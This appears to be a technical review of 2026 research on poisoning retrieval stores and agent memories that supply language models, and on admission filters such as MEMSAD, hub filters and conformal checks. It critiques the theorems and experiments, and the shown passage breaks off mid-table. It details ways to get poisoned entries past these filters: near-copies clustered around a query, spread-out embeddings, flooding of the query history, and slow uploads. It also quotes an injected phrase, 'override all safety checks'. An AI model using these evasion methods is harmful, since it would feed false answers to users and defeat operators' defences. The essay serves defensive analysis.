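Encoders for scanned documents, such as LayoutLMv3, combine a page's words, their positions and an image of the page. A forger has to keep all three consistent on a page that people can read. This could make imitation harder, but the forger also has more features to adjust. Balachandran's mimicry test never altered a page, so it doesn't measure how hard real forgeries are to make.

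### Can any content filter give a certificate?

Sharma claims to prove that an attacker with unlimited resources can always find a harmful entry that a content-based filter accepts. The theorem covers deterministic filters that use only the content of a query and a stored entry to determine whether the entry reaches the language model. It assumes that for any query embedding and any similarity threshold, some fluent text is at least that similar to the query.

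The proof starts with a fluent text close to the query and adds a false claim to the end. Sharma argues that the claim is such a small part of a long text that it barely moves the embedding, so the result still passes any similarity threshold.

The theorem is false as worded. A filter that rejects everything accepts no harmful entries, and a filter that accepts only exact copies of approved texts accepts none either. Both are deterministic and use only content. To exclude them, the theorem would have to require filters to accept useful new entries. The proof also covers only filters that apply a threshold, whereas the theorem covers every deterministic rule, including one that checks the claims in the text.

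The assumption that fluent text is dense in embedding space is easy to satisfy near a query if the same encoder handles queries and entries, as in Sharma's set-up, because the query is itself a fluent text with a similarity of 1. For arbitrary points in the space, the number of fluent texts sets a limit. If fluent English carries about four bits per token (a word or part of a word), there are roughly 2^1,000 fluent texts of 256 tokens. Getting within a cosine similarity of 0.9 of every direction in 384 dimensions takes at least 2^460 texts, and a similarity of 0.999 takes more than 2^1,700. There are thus enough fluent texts to be dense at a coarse scale but not at a very fine one, though this count doesn't show whether they are spread evenly enough.

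Appending the false claim is the weaker step in the proof. The query is short, so a claim added to it would make up much of the combined text. The proof therefore requires a long text that is equally close to the query, but the density assumption doesn't guarantee that one exists. It also requires that an added sentence shift the embedding in proportion to the sentence's length. This holds for an encoder that averages fixed word vectors, but in modern encoders each word affects how the others are represented. Sharma does not measure how far an added sentence shifts the embedding.

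Much the same conclusion follows from a simpler argument, not in the preprint, that doesn't involve embeddings. Suppose a company raises its expense limit to $50,000, and an employee stores the sentence "The expense limit is now $50,000." An attacker stores the same sentence at another company, where the limit hasn't changed. A filter that sees only the text must treat both entries alike, so it either blocks the genuine update or admits the false one. A filter that decides at random can't separate them either, because it gives both the same chance of getting in. The argument applies whenever an honest user could have written the attacker's text.

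The operator needs information from outside the text to tell the two cases apart, such as a trusted record of company policy or proof of who wrote the entry. Sharma's defence relies on signatures and a limit on how many entries an attacker can add. Sharma infers from the theorem that some record of origin must be made when an entry is written, but a trusted policy record could also distinguish the two cases in this example.

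The accompanying experiment is much narrower than the theorem. Sharma built a filter from a list of suspicious keywords, a crude measure of how predictable the text is, and a check for unusual meaning. The attack used fluent policy text and succeeded in all 15 scenarios, both with and without the filter. With so few scenarios, the true success rate could be as low as 78%.

A filter that reads the text can do better when the attack is visible in the text. GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes when Gowda asked it to classify 20 poisoned and 50 legitimate entries for each of three attacks. But Gowda points out that the poisoned entries contained phrases such as "override all safety checks". Sharma's false policies had no such phrases, so a model would have to know the real policy to recognize a false one.

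### Closeness as the warning sign

In the May 2026 preprint *MEMSAD*, Gowda reverses the usual distance check. A poisoned entry has to be close to a query to affect the answer, so the MEMSAD filter treats unusual closeness to past queries as the warning sign. For each candidate entry, it computes the cosine similarity to every query in a rolling history and combines the results:

score = ½ × highest similarity + ½ × mean similarity.

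The filter also scores a reference set of legitimate entries, 50 in the main tests, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. It rejects a candidate whose score exceeds μ + κσ, where κ is set by the operator. With μ = 0.30, σ = 0.06 and κ = 2, the threshold is 0.42. A candidate with a highest similarity of 0.70 and a mean similarity of 0.20 scores 0.45, so the filter rejects it.

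Gowda's main theorem describes the dilemma this creates for an attacker. If the score were the highest similarity alone, any small change to an embedding that lowered the score would also make the entry less similar to the nearest past query, because the two quantities would be the same. For the combined score, Gowda must also assume that its two halves don't oppose each other too strongly.

The attacker only needs a poisoned entry that is more similar to the victim's query than the fifth-closest legitimate entry is. If that legitimate entry has a similarity of 0.35, a poisoned entry at 0.40 reaches the top five. If 0.40 is also the poisoned entry's highest similarity to any past query, its score cannot exceed 0.40, so it stays below the filter's threshold of 0.42 and is admitted.

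The table gives Gowda's results for a store of 1,000 entries with κ = 2.

| Attack | Poisoned entries | Share detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, ordinary query history | 5 | 0% | 0.870 |
| AgentPoison, history of queries with the trigger | 5 | 100% | 1.000 |
| MINJA | 10 | 40% | 0.914 |
| InjecMEM | 15 | 20% | 0.816 |

The filter detects AgentPoison perfectly only if it has already seen queries containing the attacker's trigger phrase, which an operator would not normally have before the attack. With a history of ordinary queries, Gowda gives a threshold of 0.482, and entries with a similarity of about 0.45 to ordinary queries stay below it.

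The AUROC for the other two attacks looks respectable, but 6 of the 10 MINJA entries and 12 of the 15 InjecMEM entries got through. Results also vary with the encoder. In a smaller test with five poisoned entries per attack, MEMSAD caught every InjecMEM entry with one encoder and none with another.

Partial detection may not slow an attack. Gowda simulated 20 agents sharing a memory into which an attacker had put five poisoned entries. When the filter used κ = 2, the poison reached 90% of the agents after 14 steps, the same as without a filter. With κ = 1 the poison did not spread, but in a separate test on a store of 200 entries, that setting rejected 10% of the legitimate entries.

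Gowda also reports 100% detection when MEMSAD is combined with a hidden statistical watermark in legitimate entries and a comparison with 16 fixed probe queries. Gowda credits MEMSAD with the result on MINJA, because entries that an agent stores automatically can bypass the watermark check. But MEMSAD alone caught 40% of MINJA's entries and the probe queries caught 7%, so without the watermark the combination could catch at most 47%.

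The evidence on false positives is inconsistent. The main results showed none in 20 trials with 1,000 legitimate entries each. Another test with the same κ and store size gave rates of 9% and 14%, even though the query history matched the store's topics. The rate rose to 37% when only half of the history matched, and to more than 95% when the queries were random or from another field.

MEMSAD may perform worse on an agent's real memory than on these synthetic entries. Agents often write an entry after answering a query, so a legitimate entry will resemble the query that prompted it. MEMSAD may therefore be most likely to reject the entries that are most useful for later queries on the same subject.

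### What voids MEMSAD's certificate

Gowda's certificate concerns a poisoned entry that ranks among the top results for a victim's query. It compares the entry's similarity to that query, s_adv, with the highest similarity of any reference entry to the same query, s_ref. Gowda concludes that MEMSAD is certain to flag the entry if

s_adv − s_ref > κσ + η,

where η bounds the error in estimating the threshold.

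In the proof, Gowda assumes that the victim's query is already in the history and that it is typical, meaning that its similarity to the poisoned entry is not far below the entry's average similarity to the history. The second assumption can fail if a colluding user shapes the history, and Gowda acknowledges that the certificate is then void.

An attacker may not find this difficult. The query history is itself a memory bank with no admission filter, and anyone who talks to an agent with a shared memory can add to it. The history drops its oldest queries first, so if it holds 20, the size Gowda used to measure speed, an attacker who sends 20 in a row removes everyone else's.

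The certificate can also fail when all its stated assumptions hold and nobody has tampered with the history. The following counterexample is not in the preprint. Suppose the history contains one query about passwords and one about travel, and every reference entry is about travel.

| | Similarity to the password query | Similarity to the travel query | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference entries, on average | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
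| Poisoned entry about passwords | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.375 |

If the reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold at κ = 2 is 0.72. The gap between the poisoned entry and the reference entries on the password query is about 0.4, far more than the certificate requires. MEMSAD still admits the entry because its score is well below 0.72, even though it would be the top result for that query.

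The error in the proof is the claim that the reference entry closest to the victim's query must be about as close as the threshold. The threshold reflects how close legitimate entries come to any past query, but there may be no legitimate entry near the victim's query. A memory is therefore most exposed on subjects where it has few entries, which is also where a poisoned entry has the least competition.

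Gowda's synonym experiments contain a related contradiction. An attacker who knew the filter's settings replaced about four or five words per entry, and 80% of the altered MINJA entries evaded detection while remaining as easy to retrieve as before. Gowda writes that the certificate's condition still held for these entries, with a gap of 0.13 against a required 0.08. If so, MEMSAD should have caught all of them. The preprint also reports the reverse in another table, where MEMSAD detected 80% of MINJA entries after synonym replacement, and doesn't explain the difference.

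Gowda's explanation for the evasion is also incomplete. It rests on a bound showing that synonym replacements change both the detection score and the similarity to the query by at most about 0.02. A change that small can get an entry past the filter only if its score was already within about 0.02 of the threshold. Adding a check on unusual letter combinations raised detection of altered InjecMEM entries from 0% to 40%, but didn't improve detection of altered MINJA entries.

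If the filter uses only the highest similarity, its rule guarantees something narrower: whatever the attacker writes, no admitted entry can be more similar to any query in the history than the threshold allows. This guarantee does not cover queries on subjects that nobody has asked about recently. It also allows a poisoned entry to rank first wherever the legitimate entries' similarity to the query is below the threshold.

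## Groups of items that each pass the filter

MEMSAD and earlier distance checks evaluate each entry separately, so an attacker who can add ten documents can make each one look normal and still fill the results of a chosen query. The main evidence comes from two 2026 preprints by the same two researchers. The June preprint proposes an admission filter for retrieval stores, and the August preprint shows how to bypass it.

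### The filter against hub documents

The June filter targets hub documents, which are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. Some hubs arise naturally when embeddings have many dimensions, and attackers can make others. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack that places entries near the centre of a store's embeddings. The attack succeeded in up to 94.4% of cases when these entries made up 1% of the store. In the 2026 master's thesis *Hub-based memory poisoning*, Root made an AI agent's answers worse using conversations chosen for their closeness to natural hubs, without knowing what users would later ask.

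Operators can also scan the store for hubs that have already entered it, although a hub can mislead users until the next scan. The detector in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) found 90% of attacker-made hubs when it flagged 0.2% of documents, and all of them when it flagged 0.4%.

*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) describes a similar check made before a document enters the store. The filter keeps 5,571 reference queries, made up of real user queries and the centres of 500 topic clusters, and records how similar each query is to its tenth-best document in the store. A candidate that beats this value would appear in that query's top ten. The filter holds back any candidate that would do so for too many reference queries. Pathak and Sharma set the limit at 0.07% of the reference queries, or about four, so that 1% of 5,000 ordinary documents would exceed it.

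| Type of document | Share held back |
|---|---|
| Attacker-made hubs aimed at all queries | 100% |
| Attacker-made hubs aimed at one topic | 92.5–100% |
| Attacker-made hubs realised as strings of words | 91% on average, 79% in the worst run |
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |
| Natural hubs | 86% |

The last row shows a serious drawback. The filter can't distinguish an attacker's hubs from natural hubs, the 1% of documents that queries retrieve most often. Pathak and Sharma propose checking where these documents came from. Results also vary with the encoder. With E5-large, the filter caught only 58% of the hubs aimed at one topic.

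The June preprint excludes attacks on a single query and attacks that use several inconspicuous documents. It mentions a monitor for documents that converge on one region, but reports no test of it.

### Ten documents around one query

The idea of coordinating poisoned items predates retrieval stores. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked classifiers whose operators first removed anomalous training examples. One of the defences discarded every point far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. Six poisoned points in the same place pass this check, because each has five neighbours at distance zero. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, designed without these defences in mind, failed against them.

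In that example, the poisoned points make each other look normal. The hub filter, by contrast, doesn't compare candidates with each other, so a tenth near-copy scores no higher than the first. The attacker only has to find one place near the target query where the filter accepts an item, and can then add near-copies there.

The best place for an attacker's document is usually the embedding of the target query itself. A document there ranks above the tenth-best result for that query and for any reference query close by. The filter admits the document if there are fewer than about four such reference queries. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested this on 100,000 financial, medical and scientific documents with BGE-large, a widely available text encoder. The filter would have admitted such a document for 50.6% of the 10,200 queries. The share was higher for queries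 far from the average query (60.9%) than for those near it (38.4%), because queries far from the average have fewer reference queries around them.

For the remaining queries, the attacker can move the document slightly away from the average query. After the median shift needed, the document still had a similarity of 0.986 to the target, well above the 0.68 or so that was enough to reach the top ten. In angles, the attacker can place documents anywhere within about 47 degrees of the query, while the tight group in the preprint stays within about 11 degrees. The attacker has this much room because a question and a passage that answers it use different words, so even good answers lie some distance from the query.

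Pathak and Sharma then placed several documents around the accepted point, with small random differences. One document took one of the ten places, three took three, and ten took an average of 9.96. On an approximate search index of the kind production systems use, ten documents took 9.9 places. As with other nearest-neighbour banks, the attacker does not need more documents when the store is larger.

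These documents were embeddings that Pathak and Sharma chose directly. For an end-to-end test, they wrote ten passages of ordinary text per target. Each passage repeated the query's words and then gave an invented code as the correct answer. The hub filter admitted all ten, and they filled all ten places. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model from 2024, then gave the invented code in 88% of its answers, compared with none without the passages.

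This case favoured the attacker because all the retrieved passages agreed and the invented code contradicted nothing the model had learned in training. A false version of a familiar fact might work less often. Voting over the retrieved passages would not have helped, because it relies on most of them being unpoisoned.

Other search designs are harder to fill with poisoned passages. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, added three poisoned passages per query to systems that return five passages. The three took a majority of the places for 53% of queries when they went straight into the final ranking, but for only 20% when they first had to pass a keyword search. Pathak and Sharma did not test keyword search, but their passages might do well there because they repeat the query's words.

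### Filters that examine the whole batch

The obvious defense is to compare the documents in an upload with one another. Pathak and Sharma built a filter that measures how similar each document is to the others in its batch, and set it to flag 1% of legitimate single-topic bulk uploads. It caught every tightly clustered group. The attacker can respond by spreading the documents out, and loses surprisingly little by doing so.

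In the attack, each document's embedding is a common centre plus δ times a random unit vector perpendicular to it, rescaled to length 1. Its similarity to the centre is 1/√(1 + δ²). In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two such documents have a similarity of about 1/(1 + δ²), the square of their similarity to the centre. A document can therefore be fairly close to the query but much less similar to the other documents in its group.

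The next table gives these similarities, calculated from the two formulas, for several values of δ. The last column gives Pathak and Sharma's result for one random seed with all their filters combined. Their filters include a third, which checks whether the documents in a batch would appear in the results of the same reference queries.

| Spread δ | Similarity to the centre | Similarity to each other | Places taken by documents that passed every filter |
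|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

At a spread of 1.00, the documents are so far out that a third of them no longer reach the top ten. With the best spread, the attacker kept 4.5 of the ten places on average over five seeds. Raising the filters' allowed false positive rate to as much as 10% didn't lower this number. The attacker kept 8.8 places with only a fifth of the reference queries, and kept 7.8 on a second collection of general web text.

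An average of 4.5 could mean four or five places for every target, or all ten places for nearly half of the targets and none for the rest. In the first case the model would usually receive more legitimate passages than poisoned ones, while in the second the attacker would fully control some answers. The count also holds only if the operator removes just the flagged documents, and an operator who saw half of an upload flagged would probably hold back the rest.

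A group filter works only if it checks the group's items together. Large stores spread their entries over several servers. Pathak and Sharma found that if each server checks only its own additions, an attacker whose documents land on different servers goes unnoticed. Uploading one document a week from different accounts should likewise evade a filter that compares only documents added within a short period.

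### Five encoders, and the gap between embeddings and text

Pathak and Sharma repeated the attack with five encoders, setting up the reference queries and thresholds anew for each one.

| Encoder | Average similarity between queries | Places taken, hub filter only | Places taken, combined filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.06 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| BGE-base | 0.36 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 0.42 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
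| GTE-large | 0.72 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 0.74 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

The attack works on all five models. The exact number of places is less informative because it depends on the reference queries and thresholds, which were new in this test. With BGE-large, the attacker had 8.8 places here and 4.5 in the main test.

The table also casts doubt on Pathak and Sharma's claim that the attack succeeds because of anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a narrow cone. The second column measures anisotropy, and the attacker did about as well with the least anisotropic encoder as with the most anisotropic. The calculation with δ suggests a simpler cause. The attack needs many dimensions and a wide gap between the similarity real documents reach and the similarity an attacker can reach, and neither requires anisotropy.

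None of the August experiments shows readable text getting past the combined filters. The passages in the 88% test faced only the hub filter, and they probably formed a tight group, since they all began with the same words. The spread-out groups consisted of embeddings rather than text. Pathak and Sharma also made text for a group by swapping words until the embedding fitted. These documents took 9.2 places, and seven of the ten took a place and passed the filter. But they were gibberish, and a filter based on predictability flagged all text of this kind.

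Groups of readable passages seem to stay close together in embedding space even when their wording differs. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, had a language model write six passages supporting each false answer, with little overlap in vocabulary. A filter based on shared words caught none of these groups. A filter that flagged passages whose E5 embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.95 caught 85.8% of the groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of legitimate same-topic pairs. At a threshold of 0.90, it caught 98.6% and wrongly flagged 12.1%.

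This is better than chance, but the 1.8% rate applies to each pair. Six legitimate passages form 15 pairs, so if pairs were independent, about 24% of such groups would contain at least one flagged pair. Lee and Kim's attacker also varied only the words and did not try to spread the embeddings apart.

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scans a whole store for groups of three or more documents that are all unusually similar to each other. In the paper's tests, it missed 96.1% of the malicious documents when the attacker optimised them to be close to the question and far from each other. This spread-out attack succeeded against CleanBase in 37.3% of cases, less often than the original attack did against an undefended system (48.8%).

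### A limit for every filter of this kind

Pathak and Sharma argue that no group filter can do better. They prove this for filters that use only the embeddings of the documents in a batch and the reference queries.

Let A be the probability distribution of attack batches, and B that of legitimate batches of the same size. The total variation distance between them, TV(A, B), is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same set of batches. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof has four steps:

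1. A filter that always treats the same batch in the same way divides all possible batches into those it flags and those it passes. Let F be the set of flagged batches.
2. The detection rate is the probability that an attack batch lies in F, or A(F). The false-positive rate is B(F).
3. A(F) − B(F) is the difference for one particular set, so it cannot exceed the largest difference for any set, which is TV(A, B).
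4. A filter that decides partly at random behaves like a fixed filter drawn at random. Its detection rate minus its false-positive rate is an average of differences that each stay within TV(A, B), so the average does too.

Therefore

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV(A, B).

For an invented example, suppose that a filter can tell only whether a batch is tight, medium or loose.

| | Tight | Medium | Loose |
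|---|---|---|---|
| Attack batches | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Legitimate batches | 5% | 50% | 45% |

Tight and medium batches are more common among attacks than among legitimate batches, by 5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the total variation distance is 0.15. A filter that flags both types catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 55% of legitimate batches. This 15-point difference is the largest any filter can achieve.

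For an operator who tolerates only 1% false positives, the bound allows a detection rate of 16%, but the best option, flagging a fifth of the tight batches at random, catches only 2% of attacks. This is because even tight batches are only twice as common among attacks as among legitimate uploads.

The inequality holds for any two distributions, so applying it to vector stores requires an estimate of the distance. An attacker who can choose the spread δ will pick the value that makes the distance smallest. The limit hardly matters if that smallest distance is 0.9, but group filters of this kind are useless if it is 0.01. Pathak and Sharma say they support a value near zero with experiments and a geometric argument, not a proof.

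The preprint's title and abstract apply the limit to all defences that act when a document arrives, but the proof covers only those whose only inputs are embeddings and reference queries. A filter that also uses the text has more information, which can only increase the distance between the two distributions. For example, it might detect that ten new passages all give the same unfamiliar code as the answer to one question. The proof also doesn't cover filters that check who uploaded the documents.

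### The classifier that did no better than chance

To estimate the distance, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack and legitimate batches. Its inputs for each batch were the similarities between documents, the shape of the group, the hub scores, the shared reference queries and the distance to the nearest reference queries.

The classifier perfectly distinguished attacks from real batches in the collection (AUROC 1.00), including random batches, very tight ones and batches on topics with few reference queries nearby. Pathak and Sharma consider this comparison unfair, because the classifier could succeed just by recognising that attacks lie in poorly covered regions. They therefore moved the embeddings of real groups of documents on one topic to places where the hub filter would admit an attack. Against these relocated groups, the AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing.

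A further test showed that the classifier had succeeded earlier only because of where the batches lay relative to the reference queries. The shape of a batch gave no usable signal, since an attacker can copy the shape of a legitimate one. The AUROC of 0.46 therefore suggests that these features cannot separate legitimate uploads from attacks if both occur in the same places. The test does not show that legitimate uploads occur there, because the relocated embeddings did not come from real documents.

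Pathak and Sharma also read too much into the classifier's failure. They treat the result of their best classifier as an upper limit for all filters, which would be correct only if no better classifier existed. A filter that works gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, but one that fails doesn't give an upper bound, since another filter might find a difference that the first missed.

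The preprint's most quoted comparison uses a detection rate of 4.2% at 1% false positives. That detection rate depends mainly on how many relocated groups the test contained. The classifier flagged 3.8% of the relocated groups. If it flagged almost no natural batches, as the AUROC of 1.00 suggests, relocated groups made up about 26% of the legitimate batches, because 3.8% of 26% is about 1%.

The same reasoning gives the detection rate for other shares, although the preprint does not include this calculation. Suppose a share λ of legitimate batches is indistinguishable from attacks and the filter correctly admits all the others. To keep its overall false-positive rate at 1%, the filter can flag a share 1%/λ of the indistinguishable batches, so it catches the same share of attacks.

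| Share of legitimate batches that look like attacks | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

If such uploads are rare, the overall statistics don't show this limit. But the filter achieves its perfect detection rate by rejecting every legitimate upload of this kind. It would always reject the first documents on a new subject, even though its overall false-positive rate looked acceptable, and adding new subjects is one of the main reasons to update a store.

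### How common are uploads that look like attacks?

None of these studies counts them directly. The perfect score against real batches suggests they are rare, since the test included topics with few reference queries nearby. However, all these topics were already in the collection, and the reference queries included the centre of every topic cluster. Each topic therefore had at least one reference query fairly close to it, while a new subject would have none. A better test would remove whole subjects from both the store and the reference queries, then upload the removed documents.

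CleanBase's false positives give a rough idea of how often ordinary documents form tight groups. Jin and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary documents on average, ranging from 0.1% in a collection of scientific abstracts to 4.0% in a collection of encyclopedia passages. In a collection of 2.68 million documents, the rate was 1.8%, or about 48,000 documents. But some of these groups cover well-covered topics, and the hub filter's reference queries would help distinguish those groups from attacks. CleanBase also ignores looser groups, which are more like the spread-out attack.

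Li and colleagues measured the overlap with real text, though only after retrieval. They scored how tightly the retrieved passages cluster around the query and compared poisoned results with clean ones. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.74 for seven encoders, well above chance but well below 1.00. Legitimate passages about the same person or event often looked coordinated. When they removed the tightest cluster from every result, accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2% on one set of questions. For most queries where accuracy fell, the removed cluster held the only passages that supported the answer.

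The position of the attacker's documents might also help a filter detect them. They lie closer to a query than most real documents do, so they may fall in regions with many queries and few documents. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* reports that attackers can use such regions, and that a filter whose test points came from the documents missed the entries placed there. A filter could therefore treat a document as suspicious if its embedding resembles a question's embedding. But it would also flag help pages and forum threads, which often begin with the exact question they answer.

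The share of batches that cover a new subject probably differs between stores. A company wiki gets a group of documents on a new subject with every product launch, whereas an archive of tax rulings may go years without one. An operator can estimate the share by counting the past batches whose documents would have entered the top ten results for almost no reference queries. The reference queries must date from before the upload, since later ones will already cover the new subject.

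### Watching which queries retrieve a document

A new product manual and an attack may look the same on arrival, but people will ask many questions about the product. Pathak and Sharma's detector uses this difference after retrieval. For each query, it checks how many of the top ten documents are recent and how many different queries have retrieved the same group of recent documents. It flags a recent group that almost no query except one has retrieved.

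In a test with 300 legitimate uploads on new topics and attacks on 300 queries, the detector caught all the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It raised no alarm for the 714 ordinary queries that had retrieved the legitimate uploads. Since it caught 300 out of 300, its true detection rate for attacks of this kind is probably at least 99%.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) independently found a similar signal. Its detector computes the share of each document's retrievals that come from sensitive queries rather than harmless ones. If sensitive queries retrieve a document nine times and harmless queries retrieve it once, the document scores 0.9. Of the signals the paper compared, this was the most reliable across different collections. The operator has to decide which queries are sensitive, and a legitimate document about a sensitive subject, such as payroll rules, will also score close to 1.

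The 4.2% and 100% figures come from different tests, although Pathak and Sharma present the rise as the value of knowing the demand for a document. The uploads that confused the classifier were artificial groups in regions with few queries. The uploads in the second test drew real queries, an average of about 2.4 each if every query retrieved only one upload. A legitimate document on a subject that only one person has asked about would also be hard to distinguish from an attack with the second test's detector. Such subjects may be common in the regions where the classifier failed.

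The detector also needs time, because a new group of documents has no retrieval history, whether or not it is legitimate. Pathak and Sharma describe a monitor that periodically checks recent retrievals, so some users may receive poisoned answers before it raises an alarm. An attacker who needs to mislead only one person once could succeed even if the monitor later detects the attack.

Pathak and Sharma list several ways to evade the detector, none of which they tested. An attacker could target a popular query and accept fewer places in its results, or spread the documents over several popular queries. Either way, many users would retrieve the documents. Poisoned documents can also spread to related queries without extra effort by the attacker. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), poison written for chosen queries also reached 12% to 38% of other queries on the same topic, but none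 of 40 queries on unrelated topics. On a busy topic, the poisoned documents would therefore soon appear to be in demand.

An attacker could add the documents slowly, so that most no longer count as recent by the time the group is complete. Extending the period that counts as recent would help, but it would also expose more legitimate documents to false alarms.

The attacker could also send the queries. If legitimate uploads draw only two or three queries each, asking the target question in five different ways would make the poisoned group look more popular than most legitimate uploads. MEMSAD's query history has the same weakness. The operator would have to distinguish real demand from the attacker's queries, for example by counting user accounts instead of queries, which works only if accounts are hard to create.

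## Testing new entries against a fixed clean sample

Attackers get past many admission filters by changing the data that the filter compares new inputs with, such as the bank itself, a history of queries or the rest of an upload. They can't do this if the operator compares every new input with a fixed sample collected before deployment. Using a fixed sample also makes it possible to prove bounds that hold for every attack, although the main result of this kind covers only banks of outliers.

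### Filters that poisoned data can move

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compares two filters that discard any training example too far from the centroid of its class. The fixed filter uses the true centroids, which no real operator knows. The movable filter computes the centroids from all the training data, including the attacker's examples. The table shows the error rates of classifiers trained on the filtered data when the attacker added 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

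| Task | Error without poison | Fixed filter, highest error in any tested attack | Fixed filter, certified limit | Movable filter, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1% | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |

With the movable filter, the attacker's examples shifted the centroids until the filter accepted examples far outside the original region.

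A fixed filter is easier to analyse because the set of examples it permits does not change. Steinhardt and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly finds the permitted example the current classifier handles worst, then adjusts the classifier. The examples it finds can be used as an attack, and the calculation also gives an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. For the common types of classifier they studied, the attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows.

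This argument fails for a movable filter, because mixing two successful attacks can produce one that fails. Suppose a filter keeps every point within a distance of 1 from the average of all the data. Half the points are legitimate and lie at 0, and the rest are the attacker's. If the attacker puts all of them at 2, the average moves to 1 and they pass. Putting all of them at −2 works too. But if the attacker puts half at 2 and half at −2, the average stays at 0 and the filter rejects them all. A filter with its center fixed at 0 would reject all three attacks.

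The certificates are approximate because they assume that the clean data represent future inputs well and that the filter removes little important clean data. A fixed filter can also admit damaging poisoned data. On film reviews, which the classifier represented by almost 90,000 word features, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter used the true centroids.

Koh and colleagues note that centroid filters hardly change when the attacker supplies 3% of the data or less, whereas a few poisoned points close together can fool nearest-neighbour filters.

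### Ranking a candidate against the reserve

Balachandran's July 2026 preprint replaces the unknown true centroids with a real sample. Its filter, WARDEN, decides which inputs enter a bank of outliers. It computes each input's nearest-neighbour score with a fixed detector and compares it with the scores of a clean reserve. It never compares a candidate with the bank of outliers, so earlier mistakes can't influence later admissions.

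The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A group of inputs is exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. For example, 1,500 invoices collected last month and a legitimate one that arrives today are exchangeable if their scores don't reveal which one arrived today. Independent draws from an unchanging population are exchangeable.

The conformal p-value of an input is its rank among the reserve samples, written as a fraction:

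p = (1 + number of reserve samples that score at least as high) / (reserve size + 1).

With 1,500 reserve samples, an input that scores above all of them has p = 1/1,501, or 0.00067. If 14 samples score at least as high as the input, p is 15/1,501, or 0.01. A legitimate input is equally likely to take any of the 1,501 ranks, so it has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less. This limit holds for any encoder, but a poor encoder will give many outliers ordinary ranks.

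The 1% is an average over all the reserves the operator might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an operator has only one reserve, which may happen to contain few unusual but legitimate inputs. Later inputs of that kind will then look too extreme for as long as the operator uses that reserve. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for all but a chosen small share of possible reserves.

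Using one reserve for every input also makes the p-values depend on each other. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine a group's p-values into one result, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that when there are three times as many inputs as reserve samples, the false alarm rate of a Fisher test designed for 5% approaches 20.5% as both numbers grow. For 64 inputs and 1,500 reserve samples, their formula gives only 5.4%.

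### From ranks to admissions

WARDEN converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the input is legitimate. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the payout on a one-dollar bet that the input is not legitimate. Someone who bets against legitimate inputs can't profit on average, so a payout of ten dollars or more can happen at most one time in ten. They also give a family of formulas for converting p-values, from which Balachandran uses

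e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9).

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of e is exactly 1. With a reserve of 1,500, p can't fall below 1/1,501, which rules out the largest values of e. The average e for a legitimate input is then only about 0.55 (my calculation, not the preprint's), so the filter is stricter than its guarantee requires.

To choose which inputs to admit, WARDEN uses the e-BH rule from Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. For a batch of K inputs and a tolerance δ:

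1. Sort the inputs from the highest e-value to the lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(δk).
3. Admit the first k inputs, or none if no k qualifies.

The rule keeps the expected share of wrong admissions in a batch at or below δ, counting the share as zero when nothing is admitted. If the rule admits k inputs, each has an e-value of at least K/(δk), so 1/k is at most δ/K times that e-value. Each wrong admission adds 1/k to the share, so the share is at most δ/K times the sum of the legitimate inputs' e-values. The expected value of that sum is at most K. Expected values add in the same way whether or not the inputs are independent, so the guarantee holds under any dependence within a batch.

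The older Benjamini–Hochberg rule (BH) works directly on p-values and is less strict. Bates and colleagues prove that it also limits the expected wrong share for conformal p-values when the inputs are independent. Wang and Ramdas note that e-BH typically detects no more than BH when the e-values come from p-values, as they do here. In a batch of 64 with δ = 0.1, BH would admit a single outlier that scored above the whole reserve, while e-BH would reject it.

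### One batch of 64

Balachandran's main settings are a batch of 64, a reserve of 1,500 and δ = 0.1, so the k-th e-value must be at least 640/k. In an invented batch, a burst of 12 outliers arrives with 52 legitimate inputs.

| Position k | Input | Reserve samples scoring at least as high | p-value | e-value | Required e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
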